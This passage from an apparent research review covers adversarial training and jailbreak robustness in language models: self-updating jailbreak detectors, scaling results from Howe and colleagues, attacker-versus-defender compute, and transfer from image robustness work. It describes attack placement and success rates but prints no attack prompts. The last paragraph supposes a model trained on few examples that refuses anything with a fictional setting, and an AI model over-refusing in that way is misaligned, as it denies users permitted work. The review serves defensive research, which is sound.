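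Two later systems use the same idea, though neither repeats the original test. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) adds jailbreaks it has missed to a store of known examples, and reached an average detection rate of 80% after 90 attack prompts. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a system that updates a deployed classifier with 1.7 billion parameters. The system monitors live traffic for new jailbreaks and new kinds of harmful request. Each confirmed case starts a round in which three software agents produce an updated classifier, and the paper covers six rounds.

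### Larger models and more training

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) examines how model size and compute affect robustness. The experiments mostly used classification tasks, such as spotting spam, because wrong labels can be identified without a judge. The models ranged from 7.6 million to about 14 billion parameters.

Without adversarial training, larger models were often but not always more robust. On the spam task, one model was easier to attack than another, despite being more than 50 times larger. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) also found no consistent benefit from size alone. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* found no significant relationship between size and robustness, but it tested only seven models and could easily have missed a real relationship.

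In each round of adversarial training, Howe and colleagues attacked 200 new examples, added them to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from clean data. Five rounds, or 1,000 attacked examples, lowered attack success on several tasks from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5%. Larger models reached a given robustness in fewer rounds but needed more compute. Only attacked examples were scarce, since all the models had first trained on 20,000 labeled clean examples.

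Larger models also coped better with small changes to the attack. After training on attacks at the end of the text, they resisted attacks placed slightly earlier, while small models improved more slowly or stopped improving. No model reliably resisted attacks at the beginning of the text.

Howe and colleagues found that attackers gained more from extra compute than defenders did at every model size they tested. They plotted the attack compute needed for a 2% success rate against the compute spent on adversarial training, both on logarithmic scales, and the slopes were below 1. With a slope of 0.8, for example, doubling the training compute would increase the compute an attacker needs by only 74%. Larger models shifted the curves in the defender's favour, so defence might eventually take less compute than attack, but this extrapolates beyond the models they tested.

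### Which findings from images carry over

In language models that generate text, adversarial training against one attack also protects poorly against others and reduces performance on harmless inputs. The training attacks still need to target the current model rather than an old copy. When *MixAT* used attack prompts prepared against the model before adversarial training began, the share of requests on which at least one attack succeeded rose from 25% to 52.5% on Llama3-8B.

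Some results look more favourable for language models than for images. In Howe and colleagues' classifiers, clean accuracy usually stayed the same or rose during adversarial training, and robustness kept improving with more rounds instead of declining late in training. However, their method adds new attacked examples every round, which may prevent the harmful memorisation that occurs when a network sees the same images 200 times. Training on weak attacks may also give more protection against stronger ones. An image classifier trained at 1/255 had little robustness at 8/255. For language models, *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) summarises a result in which the suffix length a model is protected against grows with the square of the length used in training, so doubling the training length would quadruple the length covered.

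Catastrophic overfitting in language models needs a direct test. Xhonneux and colleagues tried a single-step version of CAPO and found that it was comparably robust to the ten-step version, with slightly worse results on ability. This is encouraging, but single-step training on images can also seem to work until robustness suddenly collapses, and the researchers don't report checking for such a collapse.

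Clarysse and colleagues found that adversarial training can hurt when there are few training images, but this effect is also untested in language models. Rewordings that disguise a harmful request resemble directed attacks, since they hide the information that identifies it as harmful. A model trained on only a few dozen requests might learn to refuse anything with a fictional setting, for example, instead of recognizing the harmful request inside it. One could test this by fine-tuning the same model on 10, 100 and 1,000 harmful requests, with and without an attack, and comparing the two versions at each size on unseen jailbreaks and on XSTest.
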